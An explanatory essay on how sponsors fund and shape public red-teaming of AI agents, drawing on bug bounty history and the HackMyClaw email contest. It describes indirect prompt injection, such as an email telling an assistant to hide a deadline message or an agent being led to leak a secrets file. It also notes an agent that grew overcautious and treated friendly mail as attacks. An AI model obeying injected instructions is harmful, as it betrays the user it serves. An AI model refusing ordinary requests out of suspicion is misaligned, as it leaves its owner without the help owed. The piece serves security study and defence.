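# Who pays for public adversarial testing of AI agents, and how the money shapes it

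## What is public adversarial testing of an AI agent, and what has to be paid for?

Public adversarial testing lets outsiders attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. An organiser publishes rules, anyone who accepts them may join, and people who succeed can win money or a place in a ranking. Software companies have long invited strangers to look for flaws in their programs on similar terms. In the past few years, security companies, AI developers and governments have extended the practice to language models, and increasingly to AI agents, which are language models that can act for a user through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. Many of the organisations that fund these tests have a stake in what the testers find.

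### How an agent can be attacked through what it reads

Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent produces text that sets off actions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this process as a loop. The model's output selects a tool and fills in the details of a command, software runs the command, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. For example, an email assistant might fetch the inbox, then use the result to choose which messages to open or flag.

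The material that tools return is the weak point, because a language model receives it in the same stream of text as the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. NIST traces many security flaws in language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in fetched material, but the format of the input doesn't enforce this.

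*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant that complies returns a summary that omits the deadline. The attacker needs no password and only has to send an email. Most agents keep a log of their actions that would reveal the trick, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for users to check.

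A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is a user who types it into the conversation. It is indirect when a third party hides it in material the agent reads, as in the email example, and the user is then often the victim. Some official sources call indirect injection "agent hijacking". A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own rules, for instance to produce content that its developer has forbidden. Jailbreaks and injections use overlapping techniques, but a test may reward one and ignore the other. This depends on the test's scope, which is the set of systems, kinds of failure and methods of attack that its rules allow and reward.

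### Red-teaming, in public and under contract

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Much of it happens in private. A developer hires a few firms or vetted individuals, gives them access, and sets pay and confidentiality terms by contract. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that organises many of the large public events, also runs private tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that participants in the private tests sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes work on models without guardrails, while the public platform offers only versions with guardrails. A private test can therefore examine what a model would do if its guardrails failed.

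The public offers a variety of attackers and techniques. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page that sells the service to developers, promises attack techniques that no internal team could replicate. This is advertising, but there are reasons to take it seriously. NIST warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit, and a crowd brings at least more time and luck. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a developer would probably never have met by hiring security firms.

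Public tests come in two main forms. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a flaw. A competition is a time-limited event with a fixed prize pool, set tasks and a ranking. A bounty's sponsor pays only for findings but cannot know the total in advance. A competition's sponsor knows the prize total from the start and also gets a record of failed attempts, which bounty programmes rarely receive. The terms are used loosely, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, calls one of Gray Swan's three-week competitions a "bug bounty".

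An organiser can use the recorded failures to calculate an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by chats, in which a participant tries an attack and sees the agent's response, rather than by submissions, in which the participant asks for a verdict. If someone tries twenty versions of an attack, submits four and succeeds with one, the rate is 5% by chats and 25% by submissions.

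The rate also depends on how much help the attackers get. Participants in that test could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn, and they warn against reading them as the real-world frequency of attacks. Even a low rate offers limited reassurance, because one successful attack can be enough to compromise a whole system, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition, points out.

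### What a test consumes

Prizes are the most visible cost. Model calls also cost money, because every attempt runs the model whether or not the attack works, and an agent may call the model several times before it answers. The organiser buys this computing, or a developer donates it as credits or free access.

Then someone has to build a simulated environment for the agent to act in. The email test needs an inbox, plausible messages, tools that respond when the agent calls them, a marked place for the attacker's text and a precise definition of the harm. For coding agents, Dziemian and colleagues copied open-source projects and imitated the way programmers review each other's changes. For agents that operate a screen, they built small websites such as booking systems. In other scenarios, a second language model sometimes made up the tools' replies, a saving that may have affected the results.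 Attacks succeeded less often in the coding scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because they built those scenarios from real transcripts. If so, a cheap simulation can make an agent look weaker than it is.

The environment also has to keep the agent from escaping. Kahn reports that Gray Swan attacks its own environments to see whether an agent could escape, has third parties do the same, and monitors agents during tests.

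Judging takes both software and people. In the email example, a program can check whether the agent marked the message as read, but a person or a model has to read the summary to decide whether it concealed this. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model, which scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion. They set the pass threshold at 7 based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Automated judges make mistakes, so competitions may also need experts to hear appeals.

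Running the event also costs money, because staff have to register participants, catch people with two accounts, release new tasks, remove duplicate attacks and pay the winners. They also have to keep testers interested between events. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the company's community of testers would be shrinking without that work, partly because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

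Repair is the last expense, and the developer normally pays for it, whoever paid for the prizes. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting a particular piece of code, but prompt injection has no such piece of code to correct. The defences that NIST lists include further training, detectors for injected text, and systems that limit the model's access on the assumption that it will sometimes obey an attacker. Some of these defences add a permanent running cost. For example, one defence against direct attacks sends several altered copies of each prompt to the model and combines the answers, so every request takes several model calls.

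Collecting many attacks does not fix the agent, either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain many repeats of one attack. Someone has to sort the attacks before they are useful, and test the agent again after it is repaired. A sponsor that budgets only for prizes pays for finding problems and leaves others to pay for the sorting, repair and retesting.

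### Support that never appears in the prize pool

Some of the most valuable contributions are in kind, such as access to models. The competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* included several unreleased models, which outsiders could not have attacked at any price without the developers' cooperation. The form of access also affects the results. For the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them use by default, so the results describe the models alone, and a product with its filters on might do better.

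Government bodies also contribute expert judgement. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped to fund the earlier competition, and according to Gray Swan (2025) it also helped to calibrate the automated judging and handled every manual appeal. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was a co-judge. In the later competition, CAISI helped to design the analysis and was to receive data in return, including the participants' attack strategies, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

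Public testing depends on legal permission, which costs almost nothing to give. NIST lists banning users who appear to have malicious intentions as one of the ordinary defences of an AI service, and a tester's messages look much like a criminal's. Testers therefore need a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith within the rules. Without one, testers carry the legal risk themselves.

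According to Gray Swan, only a small minority of participants in the earlier competition won cash prizes, so the sponsors got most of the labour for free. The question of who pays therefore covers participants who contribute their time, as well as those who fund the prizes and anyone else whose withdrawal would stop the test or change what it could examine.

### From sponsor to developer

A sponsor gives money, credits or model access to an organiser, who designs and runs the test. Participants attempt tasks set by the organiser, and their successful attacks go to the developer, the company that makes the model or agent. Each party can affect the result at a different point.

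Sponsors influence a test early, when its scope is set. Anthropic proposed the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and made suggestions about its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. Both companies had models in the test. Their engineers know where agents are fragile, which is a good practical reason to involve them, but it means that companies being tested helped decide what the test would be.

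The organiser turns a broad aim into tasks, decides how much the attackers may see, sets the standard for success and usually writes the report. It may also have commercial interests. Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises automated testing and protection products alongside the public platform, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of the company's security platform. The rules of the earlier competition, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, address one possible conflict of interest by stating that the company does not train its own defences on participants' attacks.

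Participants decide which model to attack, how long to persist and which attempts to submit. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The organisers hid the models' names and varied their order from person to person so that participants' opinions of particular companies would not affect the results.

The developer chooses which version of a model to supply for testing and decides what to repair afterwards. It may also influence what is published. When Gray Swan ranked the models from the earlier competition, seven stayed anonymous at the request of the laboratories. Often the developer is also a sponsor, so one company can help set the scope, comment on the draft report and control the repairs. This doesn't prove that a company has distorted a result, but it makes the independence of the judges important. UK AISI was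 a reasonable choice to judge appeals because, although it was the main sponsor, it had no model in the competition.

### The five kinds of payer

Payers' motives are often mixed. The security vendor Cato Networks plans to strengthen AgentSense, its product for protecting agents, by using the weaknesses that outsiders find in it, according to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A contest also draws attention to the vendor's products, and CrowdStrike's announcement of its own challenge directs readers to its AI security product. Reflection AI's reasons for co-sponsoring a competition, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report*, are to support the safety ecosystem and to improve future models and safeguards.

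| Payer | What it wants from a test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | To find out whether an AI assistant can withstand strangers | HackMyClaw, an individual's public challenge |
| Security vendor | Weaknesses to fix in its product, and publicity for it | Cato Networks' challenge to break AgentSense |
| AI developer | Reports of flaws in its own products before criminals use them | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
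| Group of co-sponsors | Attack data and better safeguards, at a shared cost | Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black challenge, with Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors |
| Government | Evidence about current models and better ways to measure security | UK AISI, main sponsor of the 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge |

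## What did paying for software flaws teach?

For most of the 1990s, finding flaws in other people's software was unpaid work. People who found a flaw could publish it or report it to the software's maker, who might ignore them or threaten legal action. From 1993, many published on Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members favoured full disclosure, which means releasing the details of a flaw at once, even if no fix exists. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) traces this policy to hacker and open-source communities and credits it with forcing software owners to acknowledge and fix flaws.

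Software makers complained that criminals read the same list. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy". The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a repair or an agreed delay. Most people then called it "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. The Hacker News (2013) still described it as giving a company as much time as it wanted. A finder who accepted those terms worked for nothing and gave up the main way to press the company to act.

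### Who started paying, and what they got

The first regular buyers were security companies that had not made the flawed software. iDefense, which sold warnings about computer threats, began buying flaws from outside finders in 2002. TippingPoint, which made network security equipment, started a similar program, the Zero Day Initiative, in 2005. Both companies reported the flaws to the software's makers and gave their own customers warning or protection before a fix was available. These buyers had no reason to deny that a flaw existed. But their customers had an advantage only until everyone else got the fix, so the buyers were not harmed when a maker took a long time to release one.

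The Zero Day Initiative also bought publicity through Pwn2Own, a contest that began at a Vancouver security conference in 2007. A contestant who took over a laptop could keep it, and in the first year the initiative paid $10,000 for the winning flaw. It then passed the details to the maker, which got a valuable report for free.

At the same conference in 2009, the researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov announced "No More Free Bugs". They argued that software companies paid employees and consultants to find flaws, while outsiders did the same work unpaid and at legal risk.

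A few software makers had already begun to pay. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in a test version of its browser in 1995, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, started its bounty in 2004, according to *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive* (Greenberg, 2013). Google began paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010. Microsoft resisted until 2013, then offered up to $100,000 for new ways to bypass the defences built into Windows. It also paid for flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer. Those flaws had few other buyers, and Microsoft could fix them before release.

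The US Department of Defense announced its first bounty program, Hack the Pentagon, in March 2016. The program ran for less than a month that spring, covered a few public websites and admitted only people who had registered and passed a check. About 1,400 people registered, and the department accepted 138 reports as valid. It said the program cost $150,000, about half of which went to the finders, and that an ordinary audit would have cost over $1 million. The comparison is loose, because auditors work through an agreed list while bounty hunters choose where to look. Still, after 2016 it was harder for a company to argue that inviting hackers was too dangerous.

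Other buyers want the flaw to stay open. Brokers buy working attacks and sell them to governments, whose police and intelligence agencies use them to get into phones and computers. A repair would make the attack useless, so the finder is also paid to keep the flaw secret. In 2015 one broker, Zerodium, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, ten times Microsoft's top bounty in 2013. Criminals also buy flaws. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research by Allodi that found underground prices at or above the level of legitimate bounties. Software makers have mostly not tried to match such prices. They can offer legal safety and public credit, which a broker cannot, and many finders would not sell to a broker anyway.

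### How much security the money bought

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) provides the best early evidence on the value of bounties. It compares about three years of the Chrome and Firefox programmes, in which Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. The reports they paid for accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

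Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 reward, while Google paid between $500 and $10,000 on a sliding scale, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. Google's average works out at under $1,200, so it got more than twice as many rewarded reports as Mozilla for almost the same money. Finifter and colleagues describe Google's scheme as combining low expected payouts with high potential ones, somewhat like a lottery. The figures can't show that the sliding scale caused the difference, since the browsers also differed in design and in how many serious flaws they had.

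They also compared the rewards with the cost of staff. Network Computing reports that they put average rewards at $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, against about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. A programme that cost about as much as one employee was finding roughly a quarter of the flaws. But these figures count only the rewards, not the time employees spent reading invalid reports. That omission mattered little in 2013 but matters a great deal now.

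Maillart and colleagues studied how finders spread their effort, using dated records of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Finders found most flaws within weeks of a programme's launch. After that, the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, finders discover about 40% as many flaws in the tenth week as in the first, and about a fifth as many in the last week of the first year.

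Their explanation is that each person has a particular set of skills and habits, finds the flaws those can reveal, and then stops finding more. In their model, each find reduces the chance of another by a constant factor. Later flaws pay more on average, but the reward grows more slowly than the chance shrinks, so a hunter does better to move to a newly launched programme. An organisation that wants steady testing therefore needs a supply of new people. The curve is an average, and some programmes departed from it. Twitter's rate of discovery, for example, stayed almost constant.

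Paying more may do little to keep people interested. Oyama and colleagues summarise a study by Sridhar and Ng of more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes. It found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to price, which Sridhar and Ng took to mean that bug hunters work mainly for reasons other than money.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) got a different answer by separating ordinary flaws from valuable ones. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. The study compared the flaws reported in the 18 months before the change with those in the six months after, and used two Google programmes with unchanged rewards as a check. The total rose by about 37%, but tests that accounted for existing trends did not clearly show that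 the higher reward was the cause.

The effect on the best reports was stronger. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose 211%, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while their average reward rose 157%. The ratio of those two percentages, the elasticity, is about 1.3, compared with 0.24 for all flaws of high or critical severity. There were few exceptional reports, and the plausible range for their elasticity is 0.4 to 5.4, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

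The number of newcomers per month hardly changed. Google got more from people who already took part, and it attracted a few very productive new ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find flaws incidentally and care little about the price, while a few professionals care a lot. If so, their result and Sridhar and Ng's can both be right, because a median across ordinary programmes mostly reflects the incidental finders. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and the study used the company's private data, which outsiders cannot check.

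### The people doing the work

A programme can be cheap for the sponsor because finders go unpaid when they search and find nothing. Finifter and colleagues found that the typical recipient had received a single reward, and that bounty hunting did not usually pay as much as a full-time job. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) reports that hunters are uncertain about their rewards and often disappointed by how programmes respond to them.

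In *Bounty Everything*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Ellis and Stevens (2022) mainly criticise bounty work for being gig work. They interviewed hackers and traced the rise of platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which now act as intermediaries between most finders and the companies that pay them. They write that programmes welcome people from many backgrounds but don't give them the job security or access that a company's own security staff have. Interviews are good evidence of how such work can go wrong, though they can't show how often it does. The criticism applies most to finders who depend on bounties, and for many finders a bounty is an occasional windfall.

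Katie Moussouris, who helped set up Microsoft's bounties, objects on practical grounds to ever higher prices for single flaws. She told Popular Science that a company should want to attract and keep in-house staff, and that such prices may leave it unable to hire the best people. She and Ellis also agreed that bounty hunters tend to live in less wealthy countries, where a dollar goes further. A bounty that looks small in California may be a good month's income there, which helps explain why prices have stayed low for so long.

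### Paying for silence

When makers became the main payers, they gained control over publication. A typical bounty requires the finder to keep the flaw confidential until the company agrees to release it. Someone who publishes early loses the reward, and may lose their place on the platform and any legal protection the programme offered. Invitation-only programmes often forbid publication, and some keep their own existence confidential. In her *Report Launch* announcement for *Bounty Everything*, Stevens described an industry that "encloses flaws", meaning that the payer comes to own knowledge that finders might once have published.

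In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre turned down $30,000 from the drone maker DJI because he considered its terms a threat to his freedom of speech, and he published an account of the dispute. Few finders can afford to refuse that much money. Most of the others presumably sign, and the public never learns what they found. This makes it hard to judge bounties from published results. Even among HackerOne's public programmes, Maillart and colleagues were able to study 35, while 45 did not disclose detailed rewards.

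Companies have a good argument for delaying publication of a flaw. Publishing before a repair gives every criminal the same information as the finder, and users can do little to protect themselves. Even after a repair, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains, attackers can work out a flaw by studying its fix in Chrome's public source code, while the update typically takes weeks to reach most users. But a flaw that criminals are already using does harm for as long as users don't know about it. Google's engineers made that argument in 2013, when they set a seven-day limit for flaws under active attack.

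Fixed deadlines give software makers time to repair a flaw without letting them delay its publication indefinitely. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in anyone's software, gives the maker 90 days from the report and then publishes. Before that, a maker could postpone a repair with few consequences, and the finder had to either wait or be blamed for publishing. The deadline is known in advance and is the same for every company, and further delay reflects badly on the maker. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled repair, and Microsoft protested in public. The next month Project Zero kept the deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for repairs that were nearly ready.

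Project Zero could hold to its deadline because Google paid its researchers a salary, so they had no bounty to lose by publishing. A freelance finder who needs the bounty is in a weaker position, and bounty rules rarely include a deadline that binds the company. Google's own bounty program makes Chrome reports public automatically 14 weeks after Google closes them as fixed, which informs the public but puts no pressure on Google to fix flaws sooner. For most other Google products, the finder has to ask for the report to appear on Google's site, and Google can refuse.

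One party can also pay for a bounty while another controls publication. The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program used by billions of devices, ran a bounty from 2019. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, paid the rewards, but the curl project decided what to publish. In the bounty's last year, the project tried to publish every report it received, including the wrong ones.

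### When finding flaws became cheap

All of these arrangements depended on the fact that a report took effort to write, so a person who sent one had probably found something. Language models made reports easy to write. Over seven years, curl's bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder. The share of reports that described real flaws fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, because people were sending in long, plausible but false model-written reports.

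Stenberg tried milder remedies before curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. According to LWN, a form asking people to declare AI use worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting to it, and anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. He also rejected an entry fee, partly because it would deter people with real findings.

Platforms and companies turned to rules on submitting reports. Oyama and colleagues note that Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward, Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam, and GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit worthless reports in bulk.

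Oyama and colleagues modeled when these rules can hurt the company they are meant to help. In their model, a company's expected cost is the sum of the damage from flaws that attackers find first, the bounties, and the staff time spent on reports. Entry rules make taking part more burdensome, so honest researchers leave until those who remain can earn enough to make up for the added burden. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules don't burden them, and they face less competition for each flaw.

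In the base case, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If handling reports cost nothing, the rules would raise the company's expected cost by about 9%. As the burden of handling reports grows, the rules raise that cost by less and eventually reduce it, but companies with more to lose from a break-in need a heavier burden before they benefit. A company that keeps readjusting its bounty never gains from the rules at the values tested. The model probably understates the rules' benefit because it has no separate group of spammers for them to keep out, but the risk of driving away good researchers still seems real.

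Then the reports improved. curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that false reports were no longer a problem. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the number of reports had doubled again, the share that described real flaws was back to about 15% or 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, wrote "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when asked what the project had done.

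curl's experience is weak evidence about whether removing the money reduced the false reports, because the project changed platforms at the same time and the models improved within weeks. It is better evidence that people will send good reports without pay when a model does most of the work. By May, as Stenberg describes in *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all of his working time on them. The flaws were real but modest, and curl had not published one of high severity since October 2023.

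In July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg's account, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), records no emergencies and no new customers, although the project had promised to keep supporting anyone with a paid contract. Companies that rely on curl evidently did not think it was worth paying to avoid the pause.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's bounties, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026 because of the same shortage of people to handle reports. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for repairing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said that the balance between finding and repair had changed. Some sponsors have begun to fund the response to reports, and Google and other donors gave $12.5 million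 to Alpha-Omega, which helps open-source maintainers with that work.

Google's rewards in 2026 are the clearest sign of how bounties change when flaws become easier to find. By March the Chrome team had received more reports than in all of 2025, and its own AI tools were finding flaws in large numbers. In two releases that summer it fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. An outsider's report is worth less to a company that would soon have found the same flaw itself. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google cut the base reward for memory errors in Chrome to $500 in May. That was the bottom of its scale in 2013. Google also raised the top prize for an attack on its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million, and said it was favouring flaws that are hard for AI tools to find.

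Google expected its total payments to rise above the record $17.1 million of 2025, so it was changing what it bought rather than simply saving money. The new prices didn't last. In October it raised the base reward for Chrome memory errors to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for some serious ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Perhaps $500 had put off some of the skilled people Google still wanted. Less than two weeks earlier, it had stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until 2027, because the vast majority of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). With one bounty raised and another paused in the same month, nobody seems to know yet what an ordinary report is worth.

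### Four claims to test on AI agents

AI agents differ from browsers, notably in being harder to repair, so any of these patterns may not hold for them. The history suggests four claims to test against evidence about agents.

1. Larger prizes bring better attacks from a few skilled people, and do little to increase the number of people who take part. If a bigger prize pool drew a larger crowd but no harder attacks, the claim would be wrong.
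2. Most of what a given crowd can find comes soon after launch, so a sponsor should pay for new testers or new targets before it pays for more time. A steady rate of new kinds of attack against an unchanged agent would refute this.
3. Once attacks are cheap to produce, the limit on security is the capacity to sort and repair them, and further spending on prizes mostly lengthens the queue. To refute this, a sponsor would have to show that extra prize money still led to more repairs without extra staff or better tools for handling reports.
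4. A developer that pays for findings will publish less, and later, than a payer with no product in the test, unless a fixed deadline binds it. Developer-funded tests that reported failures as fully and as quickly as independent ones would count against this.

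## What can a hobbyist find out with a few hundred dollars?

Some of the cheapest public tests of AI agents come from individuals with no product to sell. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval, a programmer, spent a weekend building HackMyClaw, a contest in which anyone could email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's email, files and messaging apps. Irarrázaval used OpenClaw himself and wanted to know how easily a stranger could turn it against its owner. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails and nobody got the secrets.

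The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In 10 to 20 lines of instructions, Irarrázaval told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. He also told it not to send any email without his approval, although it was technically able to. A winning email therefore usually had to get the agent to break two rules, one about the secrets and one about replying. Contestants could use any language and any trick in the subject or body of an email, but could not attack the server, flood the inbox or automate their mailings.

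### Who paid for HackMyClaw

The prize began at $100 of Irarrázaval's own money. Strangers then offered to sponsor the contest, and by 26 February the prize was $1,000. HackMyClaw (2026), the contest's own page, lists $200 each from Corgea and an anonymous donor, and $500 from Abnormal AI. It also lists $500 in API credits, which pay for model calls, next to Abnormal AI's contribution. Corgea and Abnormal AI both sell security products, so they may have wanted the publicity, but Irarrázaval said Corgea's support had no strings attached.

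Since nobody won, the main expense was over $500 in model calls, or about 8 cents per email. The cost per email seems to have risen during the contest. Irarrázaval wrote in an earlier post, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), that three days in he had spent $200 on 4,000 emails, or about 5 cents each. The remaining 2,000 or so cost at least $300, or about 15 cents each. A likely reason is that he stopped having the agent read emails in batches and instead started it fresh for each one.

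Those first three days also brought in about 1,600 of the 2,000 senders, so raising the prize to $1,000 did not produce a second wave. This supports the claim that bigger prizes do little to increase participation, but only weakly, because most of the early senders came from the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the contest did not stay there.

The legal risk was small on both sides, since Irarrázaval had invited people to attack his own agent. But he couldn't give permission on behalf of Google, which hosted the inbox. Thousands of incoming emails and rapid API calls set off Google's fraud detection, and Google suspended Fiu's account for three days.

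### How the budget shaped the test

Irarrázaval had meant Fiu to answer every email so that attackers could see how it reacted. The traffic made this too expensive, and he rewrote the contest page on the first day. He discussed the change with contestants on Hacker News, where hentrep (2026) had posted *HackMyClaw*. He once had Fiu send snarky replies to the last 50 attackers, but said he would not do it again because of the cost.

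Without replies from the agent, attackers could not learn from their failures. A public log listed the emails received but did not show how close each had come to working. One commenter found their own email there and wanted to see the agent's reasoning about it. Another compared the contest to attacking a web service that never returns a response.

Irarrázaval answered that the silence was realistic, because most OpenClaw assistants would need their owner's approval to reply. That is a fair point about cautious owners, but a serious attacker could practise on a copy. Irarrázaval had published Fiu's configuration, so anyone willing to pay for model calls could have built one and attacked it in private, though few people would spend that money for a chance at $1,000. By June, replies topped his list of things to add if he had unlimited credits, and he wrote that 20 emails back and forth are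 more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.

Irarrázaval also saved money by having Fiu check its inbox every three hours instead of every hour. At the average rate of the first three days, Fiu would find about 55 new emails in an hourly check and about 165 in a three-hourly one. A commenter called jimrandomh pointed out that when the agent reads many attacks together, the clumsy ones make the subtle ones easier to spot. A disguised request for the secrets file looks much more suspicious among twenty crude requests for the same file. Irarrázaval agreed, but said that testing each email separately would cost more. He later found that a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch did make the agent more suspicious of the rest, and he paid for the separate tests after all.

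The agent could also keep notes between emails. The contest page said Fiu didn't know it was a target, but around the 500th email Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". Some people had emailed to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. On the first evening, a commenter noticed that the public log now labelled nearly every message an attack, though similar messages had earlier passed as friendly greetings. A real attacker's email would arrive among ordinary mail, and the agent would have no such warning.

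The budget covered only one model, an expensive one. Irarrázaval suspected that smaller models would do worse and wanted to find the threshold. A commenter who ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, a cheaper Chinese model, said it gave away secrets to friends without any attack, because it lost track of who it was talking to. People who choose a model by price may be running something much weaker than Fiu.

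The contest also did not measure whether Fiu was still useful. An assistant that treats all mail as hostile will keep its secrets but be useless to its owner. When someone sent Fiu a screenshot of its Hacker News ranking, it replied that congratulations might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. A better test would mix genuine requests with the attacks and count how many of those requests the agent handled properly.

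### What 6,000 failures can show

If every email has the same chance *p* of success and no email affects another, the chance that all *n* emails fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 6,000 emails it is about 3/6,000, which is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000. If the true rate were higher, all 6,000 emails would fail less than 5% of the time.

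Even taken at face value, a success rate of 0.05% would give an attacker who sent 2,000 emails a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending email costs almost nothing.

The emails were also not independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if the first version of an idea fails, the next nineteen probably will too. Emails in the same batch affected each other, and the note in the agent's memory may have affected everything after it. There were therefore fewer independent trials than emails, so the bound goes up.

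| What counts as one trial | Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Each email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Each person, if all of one person's emails succeed or fail together | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Each email before the agent noted a security exercise | 500 | 0.6% |
| Each hourly inbox check in the first three days, if all emails in a batch succeed or fail together | 72 | 4% |
| Each expert email, if 1% of all the emails came from experts | 60 | 5% |

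The assumptions about people and batches are extreme, and the truth probably lies between those rows and the first one. The last row addresses differences among the emails. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many experts took part. But if most of the emails were casual attempts, the 0.05% bound mainly describes casual attempts. With only 60 expert emails, the contest could not rule out, at the same 95% level, a success rate of one in 25 for expert emails. This is a serious gap because Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results of their much larger competition.

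Changing the denominator doesn't correct for the conditions of the test. The missing replies, the batches and the agent's notes all made Fiu look safer than it would be elsewhere. Attackers had some advantages, since they knew which model they faced and the name of the file they wanted. But Fiu's instructions also named the file, and a named file is unusually easy to protect. One commenter thought it would be harder to stop an agent from forwarding its owner's whole inbox, because an assistant may have legitimate reasons to forward mail.

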